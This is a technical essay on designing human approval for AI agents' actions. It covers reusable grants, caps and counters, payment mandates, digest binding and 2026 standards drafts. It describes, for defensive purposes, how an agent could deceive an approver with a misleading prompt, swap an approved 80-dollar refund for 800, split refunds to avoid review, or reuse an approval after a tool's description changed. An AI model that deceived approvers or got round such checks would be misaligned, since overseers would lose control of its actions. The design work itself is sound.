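AWS calls a reusable approval a persistent trust grant and recommends it for routine operations. It says each grant should be limited to a specific command, resource or "parameter shape" (a pattern the arguments must fit), and that people should be able to audit and revoke grants. AWS rejects wildcard grants, which allow all future operations of one type with any arguments. Snowflake's session option seems to be a wildcard grant because it allows any arguments.

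AWS also divides actions by risk. As a baseline, agents can read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and external messages need stricter approval. Approvals for higher-risk actions should either not be reusable or require someone to reconfirm them at set intervals. Refunds are financial transactions, so a reusable approval for them would need at least regular reconfirmation.

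AWS's advice is sensible but leaves out some conditions for safe reuse. AWS doesn't call for a cap on the number of uses or the total amount, so a grant for refunds of up to 80 dollars each could follow the advice and still allow hundreds of refunds. AWS suggests considering signals such as request frequency and recent anomalies, but it doesn't require rechecking the facts behind the original decision. The guidance contains no measurements of how well such grants work.

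### PegasusAI Studio's decision to keep asking

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run large computations on shared computers. The agents can read logs and edit files in a scientist's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in her home directory, because a change to an agent's own settings could alter its permissions. They must also ask each time before submitting any computation, even if she has turned off prompts for routine commands.

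In one case, the agent helped a scientist reconstruct images of a black hole. The first two runs failed because some software packages were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with her approval and submitted the computation again, and all 55 jobs succeeded. Thareja and colleagues decided against letting any type of action, including resubmitting a repaired computation, run at their highest level of autonomy, where agents never ask for confirmation. They want evidence that agents can do the work reliably without human correction.

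The system collects feedback by recording what happens after each failed run and asking the scientist whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The researchers had no such feedback to evaluate when they wrote the paper, and most of the system's users were its own developers or people who already knew the underlying software. The researchers also chose the case studies themselves, so a few successes are weak evidence of how often an unattended agent would fail.

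Their caution seems right, but feedback on repairs alone won't settle the question. An agent might fix a failed computation and still waste much of the scientist's computing allowance. It would be more useful to record how often scientists refuse or change a proposed submission, and what would have happened if they hadn't. Before allowing reuse, the shop could similarly spend a month checking how many of the refunds that staff refused would have fitted the proposed approval.

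### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain recruitment systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They need to be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice problems, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. The oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The oversight requirements apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

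Article 14 doesn't mention reusable approvals or require a person to approve each action. A company could therefore use them in a high-risk system, provided that people can still notice when something goes wrong and intervene. An approval that nobody can withdraw, or whose uses nobody can see, would be hard to reconcile with those requirements. Even reviewing every action wouldn't be enough to comply if the reviewers didn't understand what they were approving.

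The article comes closest to requiring single-execution approvals in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. Their confirmation of one match can't be reused for the next. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

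## How a reuse policy is written down

A reuse policy turns a staff member's decision into fields that software can compare with each request. If she approves "refunds for broken parcels this week", the policy has to spell out what that covers, because an enforcement point can only check written limits. The policy's author must also decide what happens when a field is missing, when a request falls outside the limits and when two rules conflict.

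### The fields a complete policy needs

| Field | What it specifies | Safe default if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which agent may use the approval, and for whom | Reject the policy |
| Action and target | What the agent may do, and to which records or accounts | Reject the policy |
| Fixed arguments | Values that every call must repeat exactly | Fix every argument that the policy doesn't free |
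| Free arguments | Values that may vary, each with a range or a list | Let nothing vary |
| Maximum executions | How many times the action may take effect | One |
| Cap per use and in total | The most that one execution, and all of them together, may cost | Reject the policy if the action moves money |
| Validity period | Start and end, with a time zone | A few minutes |
| Conditions to recheck | Facts that must hold before each execution | Reject the policy |
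| Approver | Who may grant the approval, and who may withdraw it | Reject the policy |
| Delegation | Whether the agent may pass the approval to another agent | No |
| Requests outside the limits | Whether the software refuses them or sends them to a person | Refuse |

With these defaults, forgetting a field either narrows the policy or disables it. A missing list of conditions has to disable it, because software can't distinguish forgotten conditions from a policy meant to have none. An author who wants no conditions should therefore have to write "none" in that field.

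A reuse policy needs separate fields for the number of executions and the validity period. *AI Agent Approval Prompts Are Not Authorization* (Crosley, 2026) gives a sensible list of what an approval should record, including the agent, the tool, the resource, the evidence and the way to undo the action. But the list has a single field for duration, with values including one call, one run, one hour and "until manual revocation". A shop couldn't use that field alone to allow five refunds within one hour.

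Unlisted arguments are easy to overlook. Suppose the payment company later adds an optional argument to its refund call that gives the customer a bonus. If the policy treats unlisted arguments as fixed, the enforcement point will stop a call that includes the bonus. If the policy lets them vary, the agent can pay bonuses that nobody considered.

Products don't always choose the narrow default. Weavz's *Approvals* documents the policy format of a platform that connects agents to other software. A Weavz policy can require approval for the actions it matches or approve them automatically. The list of action names is optional, and an empty list restricts nothing. If someone forgets to fill it in, a policy that requires approval will produce too many prompts, while one that approves automatically will let the agent run every action that passes the other filters. A policy with no list of sources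 doesn't cover actions started by an automatic trigger, so a rule meant to require approval for every email may miss scheduled ones.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that an agent acting for another should only have authority that everyone earlier in the delegation chain also had. This restricts which actions an agent can take, but not the total number of executions. If the support agent passes an approval for 20 refunds to two other agents, each can issue 20, for a total of 40. A policy that allows delegation should make the agents share one count or divide the approved number among them.

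### A policy for broken parcels

Here is a policy for the shop's refunds, in plain structured text:

```
policy:          broken-parcel-refunds, version 1
agent:           the shop's support agent
action:          refund_order
fixed:           currency = USD
                 destination = the card that paid for the order
free:            order = any order delivered in the past 30 days
                 amount = up to 80.00, and no more than the customer paid
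max executions:  20 in all, 1 per order
max total:       400.00 per day, 1,200.00 in all
valid:           2026-12-07 09:00 to 2026-12-11 18:00, New York time
recheck:         the warehouse has scanned the parcel as returned
                 nobody has already refunded the order
granted by:      a shift leader
withdrawn by:    any shift leader
delegation:      no
refuse:          any other destination or currency
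ask a person:    any other request outside these limits,
                 or any fact that the software can't check
counted:         refunds under this policy, including the current one
```

The approver can work out the largest possible loss from the caps. Twenty refunds of 80 dollars come to 1,600 dollars, and five days at 400 dollars come to 2,000. The overall cap of 1,200 dollars is lower than both, so that is the most the shop can lose.

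By Wednesday afternoon, the agent has made 11 refunds under the policy. They total $780, including $300 paid that day. The agent then makes three requests.

The agent asks to refund 45 dollars on order 1101 to the original card. The order arrived six days ago, the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel, and nobody has refunded the order yet. This would be the twelfth refund and would bring the totals to 345 dollars for the day and 825 overall. Every field matches the policy, so the enforcement point issues the refund without further approval.

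A customer writes that she has lost her old card and gives a new number. The agent asks to refund 60 dollars on order 1102 to the new card. The amount is within the limit, but the policy refuses any refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase. No reviewer sees the request, so nobody can approve it by mistake. A customer who really has lost her card will need to contact the staff, who can check her identity.

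Suppose the agent asks to refund 70 dollars on order 1103. The refund meets the policy's other conditions, but it would bring the day's total to 415 dollars, which is over the daily limit. The request therefore goes to a staff member, who looks at the order and can grant a single-execution approval for this refund. The agent can't avoid this review by refunding 55 dollars now and 15 later, because the policy allows only one refund per order.

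Her separate approval doesn't count toward the daily cap, because the cap covers only refunds made under the policy. The agent could still pay another customer 55 dollars that day without review. A shop that worried about running out of cash, rather than about unreviewed mistakes, would count all refunds.

The policy refuses some requests and sends others to a person because its limits serve different purposes. The 80-dollar limit is the most the agent may spend alone, and a person may reasonably approve a larger amount. The rule about cards covers something that nobody should approve from a prompt. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) is stricter and would forbid software from asking a person about any action whose arguments break their declared bounds. Under that rule, the shop would have to set the hard bound on the amount well above 80 dollars and use a separate threshold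 for when a person must review the request.

### Counting in ODRL and UCON

Policy languages could limit the number of times a permission is used long before AI agents needed such limits. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a web standard published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes what people may do with digital content, such as playing a song or printing a page. *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) defines a constraint called `count` as the number of executions of an action. A permission with `count lteq 20` allows at most 20 executions (`lteq` means "less than or equal to"). Other constraints cover the date, the recipient and the amount of a payment.

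An ODRL policy can also require asking every time. A permission may carry a duty that a party must fulfil before the permission applies, and obtaining consent is one of the standard duties. ODRL also has an action for granting use to third parties and another for setting the policy that then applies to them.

ODRL has a constraint for accumulated time but none for accumulated money, so the shop would need an extension to express its 400-dollar daily refund cap. `count` belongs to a common vocabulary that W3C recommends but doesn't require, so a program could support ODRL without recognizing a `count` limit.

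An ODRL policy states a limit, but software still has to keep the count. Park and Sandhu built that step into their usage control model, UCON, in 2004. Traditional access control checks a user's attributes once, before access. In UCON, using the permission can change the attributes, and the system can check them again while the use continues. For the refund policy, leaving out the daily cap, the rule would be:

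*allow if uses + 1 ≤ 20 and total + amount ≤ 1,200*

*then set uses = uses + 1 and total = total + amount*

UCON lets the designer place the update before, during or after the use, and the choice matters when two requests arrive together. UCON is a theoretical model, not a file format, so an organization can't save its policy "in UCON" and load it into another product.

Many companies instead use general policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent or Amazon's Cedar, which evaluate rules that developers write as code. Tallam objects that these engines decide each request without a record of earlier ones. The enforcement point can include the current count in the request so that a rule can compare it with 20, but Tallam considers this bad for correctness and speed. It seems acceptable for one or two counters, though another component has to keep the count and supply it correctly. Tallam also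 objects that the engines return only "allow" or "deny" and can't send a request to a person. This objection fits Cedar better than Open Policy Agent, whose rules can return other values.

### From OAuth to payment mandates

OAuth is the standard behind most prompts that ask whether an app may access an account. It traditionally describes access using short labels called scopes, and a scope such as "payments" doesn't specify an amount or a payee. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension from 2023, lets the app send structured details instead. The shop's agent could request one refund of 80 dollars on order 1001, and the user would approve those details.

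However, describing one transaction doesn't limit the approval to one execution. The extension's common fields cover things like the type of access, the actions and the data, but not the number of uses. Each company can add fields for its own service. Unless the service marks the approval as used, the agent may be able to reuse the resulting access token until it expires.

Newer designs can have the same weakness. Jiménez's *How AAuth Brings Human Approval Into AI Agent Authorization* demonstrates AAuth, a draft protocol led by Dick Hardt, who also led the design of OAuth 2.0. A person approves the agent's request in a browser, and the agent receives a token. A developer who runs the demonstration again before the token expires has to add an option to force a new approval. By default, then, one approval covers any number of requests until the token expires.

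The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records approvals as signed mandates. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a closed mandate authorises a specific, finalised purchase, while an open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent will assemble later, such as buying a pair of shoes when the price falls below 100 dollars. If a merchant isn't sure it can meet the request, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

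Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present signs the finished purchase herself. If she will be absent, she signs an open mandate in advance that states her conditions and names the agent's cryptographic key. The agent later fills in the details, signs a closed mandate with its own key and sends both mandates. The merchant and the payment provider check that the purchase meets her conditions. The open mandate should have the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task.

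An open mandate can also allow repeated payments. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a recurrence constraint with a required frequency, from "on demand" to annually, and an optional maximum number of occurrences. Other constraints set a range for each payment's amount, a total budget and a range of dates. These cover most of the fields in the shop's policy. But an "on demand" mandate with no maximum number of occurrences and no budget allows any number of payments until it expires.

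The maximum is also slightly ambiguous. A payment passes if the limit is greater than or equal to "the current occurrences", which may or may not include the payment being checked. If the software counts only earlier payments, a limit of five allows a sixth, as does a literal reading of the European rule for low-value payments. The shop's policy avoids this by stating that the count includes the current refund.

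A more serious weakness is that AP2 relies on the shopping agent to obey the limit, even though the same specification treats that agent as a potential attacker. To stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate unless the recipient rejected the previous one. A payment provider that keeps its own record of used mandates would give better protection.

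Software can also accept a limit without enforcing it. According to its documentation, Farigate's gateway for checking agents' payments records AP2's budget and recurrence constraints as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them across payments. A user who signed a mandate with a $400 budget would have a record of that limit, but she would need another component to stop a payment that took the total over $400.

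### What current agent tools can express

Coding agents mostly use patterns to define which actions an approval covers. Claude Code's rules can allow a matching action, deny it, or require a prompt for it, but they can't include a limit on uses or an end date. Approval without these limits suits tests, which a developer may want to run 50 times a day, but not a command that publishes software to customers.

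Toolkits for building agents tend to tie approvals to a run, meaning one continuous piece of work by the agent. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, as Crosley describes it, a developer marks a tool as needing approval, and the run pauses when the agent calls that tool. A person can then approve only that call or also approve later calls in the same run, and the software saves the decision with the state of the run.

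Like AWS, Crosley recommends limiting a lasting approval to particular commands and arguments. An agent may draft emails under a lasting approval, but a person should approve each recipient before the agent sends anything. Each software release should need fresh evidence. This is practical advice from a blog, and nobody has tested whether it reduces harm.

Weavz adds a time window, so a policy can let the software reuse a previous decision for up to seven days. The policy can also filter by amount, recipient, internet domain and other details, but it has no field for a maximum number of uses or a running total. The documentation doesn't explain whether a reused decision covers only an identical request or any request that matches the policy. This matters for refunds because it determines whether approving an 80-dollar refund for order 1001 on Monday also approves a refund for order 1002 on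 Thursday.

The payment company Dakota lets a customer limit how much an agent pays and how many payments it makes within a time window, both per payee and across all payees. Suppose an agent may pay each supplier up to 500 dollars a month, and all suppliers up to 2,000 dollars in total. Five payments of 500 dollars to different suppliers would stay within each supplier's limit but exceed the overall one. Dakota warns in its documentation that software that reads only the per-payee totals would miss this. Scheduled payments count toward the limits in the window when they fall due.

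Dakota also had to decide what happens to past spending when someone edits a limit. Customers used to have to cancel the old mandate and create a new one, which reset the spending total to zero. Dakota now adds a new version to the same mandate, so past spending still counts. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left instead of $20,000. The shop's policy has a name and a version number for the same reason.

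| | Number of uses | Time limit | Limits on arguments | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code rule | No | No | Pattern | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | One or no limit | End of the run | By tool | No |
| Weavz | No | Up to 7 days | Filters, including amount and recipient | No |
| Dakota | Yes | Time window | Payee and amount | Yes |
| AP2 | Yes, optional | Expiry and frequency | Amount range and others | Yes |
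| ODRL | Yes, outside the required core | Yes | Yes | No standard term |

All but one of the systems that can specify a number of uses come from payments and digital rights. This is understandable because repeating a payment costs as much as making it the first time, while repeating a test run costs almost nothing. But agents that began as coding tools now also send messages and change live systems, and repeating those actions matters. The exception is Agent Step-Up, the experimental gateway that Kodathala and colleagues tested, which shows that a general-purpose agent tool can include a maximum number of uses.

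### Two proposals from 2026

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose standards for such policies for agents. Like Coetzee's token proposal, both are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, so neither is evidence of industry agreement. Internet-Drafts expire after at most six months.

The earlier draft, *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), extends OAuth. The agent writes a proposed policy in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. After the user reads and confirms a description, a server issues a token with an expiry time and a signed record of what the user saw, when she agreed and how the software interpreted her instruction. If one agent passes work to another, a signed chain shows where the authority came from. This version expired on 17 September 2026.

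Their example shows how meaning can be lost between the request and the rule. On the night of 11 November, the user asks the agent to "add something cheap to cart". The screen presents this as adding items under 50 dollars during a promotion, until 23:59. The sample policy allows any transaction of at most 50 dollars, and the token expires at 23:59. The user's "something" has become any number of items, and the policy doesn't mention the cart. A short illustration shouldn't be judged as a finished policy, but the record of what the user saw would help catch such gaps only if somebody compared it with the rule.

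Saha criticises this approach for not limiting cumulative spending, and proposes a protocol built around budgets. Before an action runs, the enforcement point sends the action's details to a decision service. The service checks that the arguments are within their bounds and that the action fits within any budgets, then returns a verdict and a reason. A budget can limit money, calls or anything else countable over a set window, such as 10,000 euros in 24 hours, and several tools can share one. If no policy exists for an action, the service refuses it.

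An approval in Saha's draft starts as pending and then becomes approved, denied or expired. The service checks the action again when the agent resumes, so a person can still stop everything after the approval. Each approval covers only one execution. Repeated actions run under a policy that allows them within a budget, without separate approvals. This separates a person's decision on one action from a standing rule. Whoever wrote the standing rule has in effect given the reusable approval, so it is important to know who that was.

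According to the draft's summary, software must never carry out an irreversible action without a person. The detailed rule applies this to actions that run automatically without a budget but doesn't mention those that run within one, so it is unclear whether software may issue an instant refund within a budget without a person. The draft also requires amounts among an action's arguments to be written as decimal text, and uses that form in an example, but Saha reports that the reference software rejects it. The current version expires on 5 March 2027.

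### When two rules match

Suppose the shop also has a rule that blocks refunds to customers under investigation for fraud, and a request on order 1104 matches both this rule and the refund policy. The outcome depends on which one takes precedence in the software, and a policy's author can easily get this wrong.

Suppose one rule automatically approves a refund and another blocks it because the customer is suspicious. Claude Code would block the refund, because a matching deny rule takes precedence over an ask rule, and an ask rule over an allow rule. Weavz uses the rule with the lowest priority number, and chooses the stricter decision only if the numbers are equal. If the automatic approval had priority 10 and the block had priority 100, the refund would go ahead. ODRL lets the policy's author choose whether permissions or prohibitions take precedence. If the author doesn't choose, a conflict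 makes the whole policy void, so one suspicious customer could halt refunds for everybody.

Letting denials override reusable approvals is the safest choice, because people forget the approvals they have granted. A manager who adds a denial shouldn't have to search for an old approval that might override it. But this rule also prevents anyone from writing a simple exception to a denial. If the shop denies all refunds during a stocktake but wants to keep refunding recalled kettles, it has to narrow the denial itself.

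Two approvals can also match the same request. If the shop has one policy for broken parcels and another for recalled kettles, a recalled kettle that arrives broken fits both. An agent that could choose between them would use up one cap and then use the other. Saha's draft handles this better by requiring an action that draws on several budgets to fit within all of them.

### Tool names and effects

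The shop's policy names a tool, `refund_order`, but the shop cares about money leaving its account. Its agent may have other ways to cause that effect, such as issuing store credit, changing an order's price after payment or sending a web request straight to the payment company. A 400-dollar cap on `refund_order` limits none of these. If store credit had a separate 400-dollar cap, the agent could still give away 800 dollars a day without breaking either rule.

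One tool can also have several effects. An `update_order` tool might correct a spelling mistake or redirect a parcel to a stranger, and an approval that looks harmless because of the tool's name would cover both.

Saha addresses this by labelling actions with their type of effect. A label can require stricter treatment than the action would otherwise receive. In the draft's example, a transfer of 4,000 euros would normally run automatically within a budget, but its effect label sends it to a person. A shared budget for "money paid to customers" would limit refunds and store credit together.

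A tool's effects are harder to identify than its name. Somebody has to label each tool, and the right label may depend on the arguments, as it does for `update_order`. A command line or a general web request can do almost anything, so no single label will be accurate. A shop should send such calls to a person for approval unless it can restrict them to known commands or addresses.

An approval based only on an effect can also come to cover new tools without anyone noticing. If a staff member approves "payments to customers up to 80 dollars" and the shop later installs a tool for bank transfers, the old approval would cover that tool too. This is useful for a cap or a prohibition, because the limit applies to the new tool from its first day. The shop should therefore write permissions for named tools, and caps and prohibitions for effects. In the broken-parcel policy, `refund_order` would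 remain the only permitted action, but the 400-dollar daily cap would apply to every payment the agent makes to customers without review.

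## Tying an approval to the exact action

A limit on executions protects the shop only if each execution is the action somebody approved. If a staff member approves one refund of 80 dollars, but the enforcement point records only that the agent may make one more tool call, the agent could use that call to refund 800 dollars or delete the customer list without exceeding the limit.

Binding the approval to the refund's details closes this gap. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if it commits to exactly what will run and an attacker who controls the agent can't produce it.

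### From the call to the stored action

The software puts the agent's call in a standard form, computes the digest of that form, and shows the person text generated from the same form. It then records her decision with the digest and executes the stored call.

The standard form is necessary because the same refund can be written in several ways. The amount could be "80" or "80.00", and the order number could come before or after it. Any such difference changes the digest, even though the refund is the same. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and their tools, therefore requires equivalent actions to have identical representations, whichever agent software proposed them. For the refund on order 1001, the standard form might be:

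```
action      = refund_order
amount      = 80.00
currency    = USD
destination = the card that paid for the order
expires     = 2026-12-07 15:15 UTC
order       = 1001
requester   = the shop's support agent
system      = live shop
```

The fields are in alphabetical order, and the amount always has two decimal places. The form must also be different for different actions. If it rounded amounts to whole dollars, refunds of 80.00 and 80.40 would have the same digest. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), a draft standard for approval tokens, requires software to mark certain characters so that text inside one argument can't be mistaken for another argument.

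If *a* is the call, *C* puts it in standard form and *H* is a hash function, the digest is

*h = H(C(a))*

A common choice for *H* is SHA-256, which turns text of any length into 256 bits. In Thallapelly's test data, the digest of a payment of 100.00 to an account begins with `YlHp3M4J`, and changing the amount produces a digest that begins with `dsMPtqVB`. Finding two calls with the same digest would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far beyond any computer. But a digest isn't secret, and the agent can compute the digest of an 800-dollar refund itself. So the approved digest must be stored where the agent can't change it, or carry a signature that the agent can't produce.

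A staff member can't judge a refund from its digest, so the approval prompt has to show the standard form in readable words. If the agent writes the prompt, it can describe an 80-dollar refund when the call is for 800 dollars. Kodathala and colleagues tested this kind of lie and found that it often succeeded.

The software must also confirm that the person saw the calls she is approving. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for agents in a website management system, describes two screens for approving an agent's actions, one of which let people approve calls it had never displayed. Now both screens must return the digest of the calls they showed, and the software rejects the decision if the digest is missing or doesn't match the waiting calls.

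According to the same record, the software used to continue even if it couldn't save the approval, so a destructive call could run with nothing to show who had allowed it. It now runs calls that change data only after saving the approval. It still runs read-only calls when the save fails, because stopping them would hold up harmless work.

Finally, the enforcement point runs the call it stored, so the agent doesn't have to send the details again. This also limits the harm from a poor standard form. If the form rounded 80.40 to 80, the staff member would see 80 and the shop would pay 80. If the enforcement point instead accepted a new copy of the call from the agent, the digests would match and the shop would pay 80.40.

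### Changing 80 dollars to 800

What the check can catch depends on when the amount changes:

| Where 80 becomes 800 | What happens |
|---|---|
| In the call, before the agent requests approval | The prompt shows 800, and the staff member has to notice |
| In the call, while the agent's explanation still says 80 | The prompt shows 800 from the call, and the staff member has to ignore the explanation |
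| In a new copy of the call that the agent sends after approval | The digests differ, and the enforcement point refuses the call |
| In the stored call, after approval | The enforcement point computes the digest again, finds that it differs, and refuses the call |

If the staff member approves a prompt that says 800, binding ensures that the shop pays exactly 800, even if approving that amount was a mistake.

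The last row also depends on whoever changed the stored call being unable to replace the approved digest. If the shop keeps both in an ordinary database, someone who can edit one can probably edit the other. A signature made on the staff member's phone, as in Agent Step-Up, prevents this because an intruder in the database can't sign the new digest.

### What the digest must cover

The digest has to cover every argument that can change the effect, including any the tool would fill in by default. It also has to identify the target fully. If the shop has a test system and a live one, both may contain an order 1001, and an approval for the test refund shouldn't release real money.

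The requester matters because an approval for the support agent's refund shouldn't work for another agent that obtains it. The expiry time needs protection too, or someone could extend a 15-minute approval to a year without changing the digest. Thallapelly's token stores the requester and the expiry time beside the action's digest and signs everything together, which protects them as well as including them in the digest would.

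An approval needs to specify more than a name or file location if the underlying contents can change, as with the script behind `npm test`. In UT Austin's quiz example, the request includes a fingerprint of the questions, so changing them would require a new approval.

In 2025, the coding agent Cursor had a flaw (CVE-2025-54136) that let an approval for a harmless tool later cover a harmful one. Developers could approve a connection to an outside tool described in a project file, and the approval remained valid after the description changed. The security company Check Point reported the flaw, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 by requiring a new approval whenever the description changes. An approval that expired sooner would have reduced the risk, but an attacker could still have changed the description before then.

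If the digest covers too much, harmless changes invalidate the approval. For example, if it covered the agent's explanation, changing "broken" to "damaged" would send the refund back to the staff member. For this reason, TYPO3 limits its digest to the waiting calls. The conversation and usage counters change every round, so including them would make every digest out of date.

If a share *p* of approvals becomes invalid before execution, and each repeated request runs the same risk, the average number of reviews per action is

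*1 / (1 − p)*

With *p* = 20 percent, each action needs 1.25 reviews on average, so a reviewer who handled 90 requests an hour at 30 seconds each would receive 112.5. In the earlier queueing model, her average time from request to decision would rise from 2 minutes to 8. The longer wait would give the details more time to change, so more approvals could become invalid.

Approvals for groups of actions have a similar problem. In a class exercise in UT Austin's slides, students consider what should happen if an agent has approval to publish 120 grades and one score then changes. With one digest for the whole file, the change would hold up all 120 grades. A separate digest for each student would hold up only one grade, but this approach wouldn't work if the approver had judged the grades as a set, for example by checking the class average.

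A reasonable test for whether a change requires new approval is whether it could alter the action's effect or the approver's decision. A change of recipient always meets this test, but a change to the agent's explanation does not if the prompt tells the approver to rely on the call itself.

A reusable approval lets some details vary between calls, so it can't be tied to a digest of one complete call. The digest can cover the reuse policy instead. If a staff member approves version 1 of the broken-parcel policy, raising the daily cap from 400 to 4,000 dollars changes the policy's digest and requires a new approval. The enforcement point checks each refund against the policy's limits. Agent Step-Up uses this kind of digest for its "allow similar" option, where the user's phone signs data that includes the reusable approval's digest.

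### Binding to the state of the world

A digest can show that the action hasn't changed, but the circumstances may have. Thallapelly says that an OASNT token "binds intent, not state". Even a fact included in the digest can become outdated. If the prompt shows an account balance of $500 and the balance later falls to $50, the digest of the approved text still matches.

A version check can detect such changes. Suppose the shop's database gives order 1001 a version number, which goes up with every edit. The staff member approves the refund when the order is at version 7, and the software records that number. Before paying the refund, it checks that the order is still at version 7. Many web services support this check by refusing an update if the sender's version is out of date.

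Version checks also fail on changes that don't matter. If a colleague corrects the spelling of the customer's street, the order moves to version 8 and the refund needs a new approval. Rechecking only a list of facts, as in the broken-parcel policy, causes fewer interruptions but can miss a relevant change to a fact that nobody listed. For an 80-dollar refund, the list is probably enough. For a rare action that is hard to reverse, the version check seems better, because an unnecessary review is a small burden compared with a mistake.

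The check and the action should also happen together. If the enforcement point confirms at 10:00:00 that nobody has refunded the order and pays at 10:00:01, a colleague could issue a refund in between. Ideally, the payment system would check the order and pay in one operation. TYPO3's software had a related problem when two people approved at nearly the same time. After the first approval, the agent could continue and stop again with different calls awaiting approval. The software now takes exclusive control of the agent's paused work before it compares the digests, so the second person can't approve calls she hasn't seen.

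Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing servers and networks, has used saved plans for years. An engineer asks it to work out the necessary changes and save them as a plan. After someone reviews the plan, Terraform can apply exactly those changes. Terraform tracks what it manages in a state file, and the saved plan records which version of that file it was based on. If another run has changed the state file since then, Terraform refuses to apply the plan, and the engineer has to create a new one.

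However, the state file can be out of date. If a colleague changes a server through the cloud company's website, the state file stays the same, so the version check won't detect the change. The shop would have the same problem if its order record left out refunds made by bank transfer.

Applying a saved plan normally changes the state file, so the same plan won't work a second time. Binding an approval to state can therefore make it single-use without a separate counter. Similarly, a refund that moves order 1001 from version 7 to version 8 would invalidate its own approval. But this only works if the action changes the record that the software checks. Sending an email may leave the shop's database unchanged, so the enforcement point still has to mark that approval as used.

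### Amount and payee in European payments

Since 2019, European payment law has required a form of binding called dynamic linking, under the same rules that exempt some repeat payments from authentication. When a customer authenticates an online payment, her bank must show her the amount and the payee and produce a code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid, so a code for paying a shop 80 euros can't be used to pay the shop 800 euros or to pay anyone else.

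The rules are slightly looser for a batch of payments, where the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this would let someone move 50 euros from one payee to another within the batch without invalidating the code. An agent's batch approval should also specify the amount of each payment.

Kodathala and colleagues use dynamic linking as the model for agents' approvals, but an amount and a payee aren't enough to describe most of the actions agents take. An email has no amount, and the harm may come from an attachment or an extra recipient. Even for payments, the reference text can matter if a supplier uses it to decide which invoice the shop has paid. So an agent's approval has to cover the whole call. This makes the prompt longer, and people may read it less carefully than they would an amount and a name.

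### Proposals for agents in 2026

Three designs from 2026 apply this idea to agents. They differ mainly in who describes the action to the approver and who checks the approval before the action runs.

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) gives both jobs to the service that would carry out the action. Suppose the shop's agent asks a payment company for a refund of 80 dollars on order 1001. The payment company replies that it needs approval and sends a signed description of the refund, called a challenge. The agent passes the challenge to an app, which sends it to an authorization server. The server asks the staff member for approval and issues a token if she agrees. The agent repeats its request with the token, and the payment company checks that the token belongs to this transaction and permits this refund. If the agent uses the token to ask for 800 dollars instead,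 the payment company must refuse.

The agent can't change the challenge without invalidating the signature, and the app must show the refund without relying on the agent's description of it. The approver doesn't have to be the agent's user. If an agent working for one employee requests a file that belongs to another, the server can ask the file's owner for approval.

This is a strong arrangement because the payment company knows what it is about to do and doesn't depend on the shop's software to describe it. But it only works with services that adopt the protocol. The draft also recommends single-use tokens only for actions that have a high impact or aren't safe to repeat, and doesn't require them even then. In a later version, IETF's *Txn Challenge* (2026), the server issues an access token with the approved details instead of a special transaction token. As with other access tokens, a service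 that wanted single use would have to keep its own record of used tokens.

In OASNT, the system that will execute an action first sends it to the approver's phone, which displays the type of action and every argument. If the person agrees, the phone uses a key in its secure hardware to sign a token containing separate digests of the action and the displayed text. The token can also include a digest of the exact web request. Before it acts, the executing system recomputes all the digests from its own copy of the action. It must not take the details from the token, because then it would only be checking that the token is internally consistent.

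The separate digest of the displayed text lets the executing system confirm what the phone showed, as well as what the action was. It can't prove that anybody read the text. It also depends on the phone's software accurately reporting its own condition, since a fully compromised phone could report that nothing was wrong.

Thallapelly recommends that tokens expire within 120 seconds and lets the executing system set its own maximum. The design relies on this short lifetime instead of a way to withdraw tokens. This works for a payment that is ready to go when a person approves it, but a refund that the bank will process overnight would need a new approval in the morning.

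Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes a design that the company accepted in June 2026 as decision record ADR 0030. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the software computes a digest of the whole action, accepts each approval only once, and refuses the action if any check fails. A language model can give advice, but its answer can't count as a person's approval. When the researchers tested the code, it refused actions that had changed after approval. They called it the strongest outside design they tested.

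They also found a problem with decimal numbers. The toolkit writes them the way Python does, and three of five sample numbers would have produced different digests in a checker written in another programming language. This error is safe in that the checker would refuse a valid action rather than accept a wrong one, but a shop would still have to find out why its refunds were failing. Writing amounts as text, such as "80.00", avoids the problem. ADR 0030 also leaves the display to the application that uses the toolkit, so a developer could still show the staff member a misleading description of a correctly bound action.

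| | Who describes the action | What ties the approval to it | Who checks before it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth transaction challenge | The service that would carry it out | A transaction identifier and the approved details | The same service |
| OASNT | The approver's phone, from the action it receives | Signed digests of the action and the displayed text | The system that executes the action |
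| ADR 0030 | The application that uses the toolkit | A digest of the whole action | The toolkit |

Like the two policy proposals from 2026, the OAuth challenge and OASNT are drafts by individuals. Among other drafts with related aims, IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a signed record of an approval for one exact action. An outsider could check this record without relying on the company that ran the agent.

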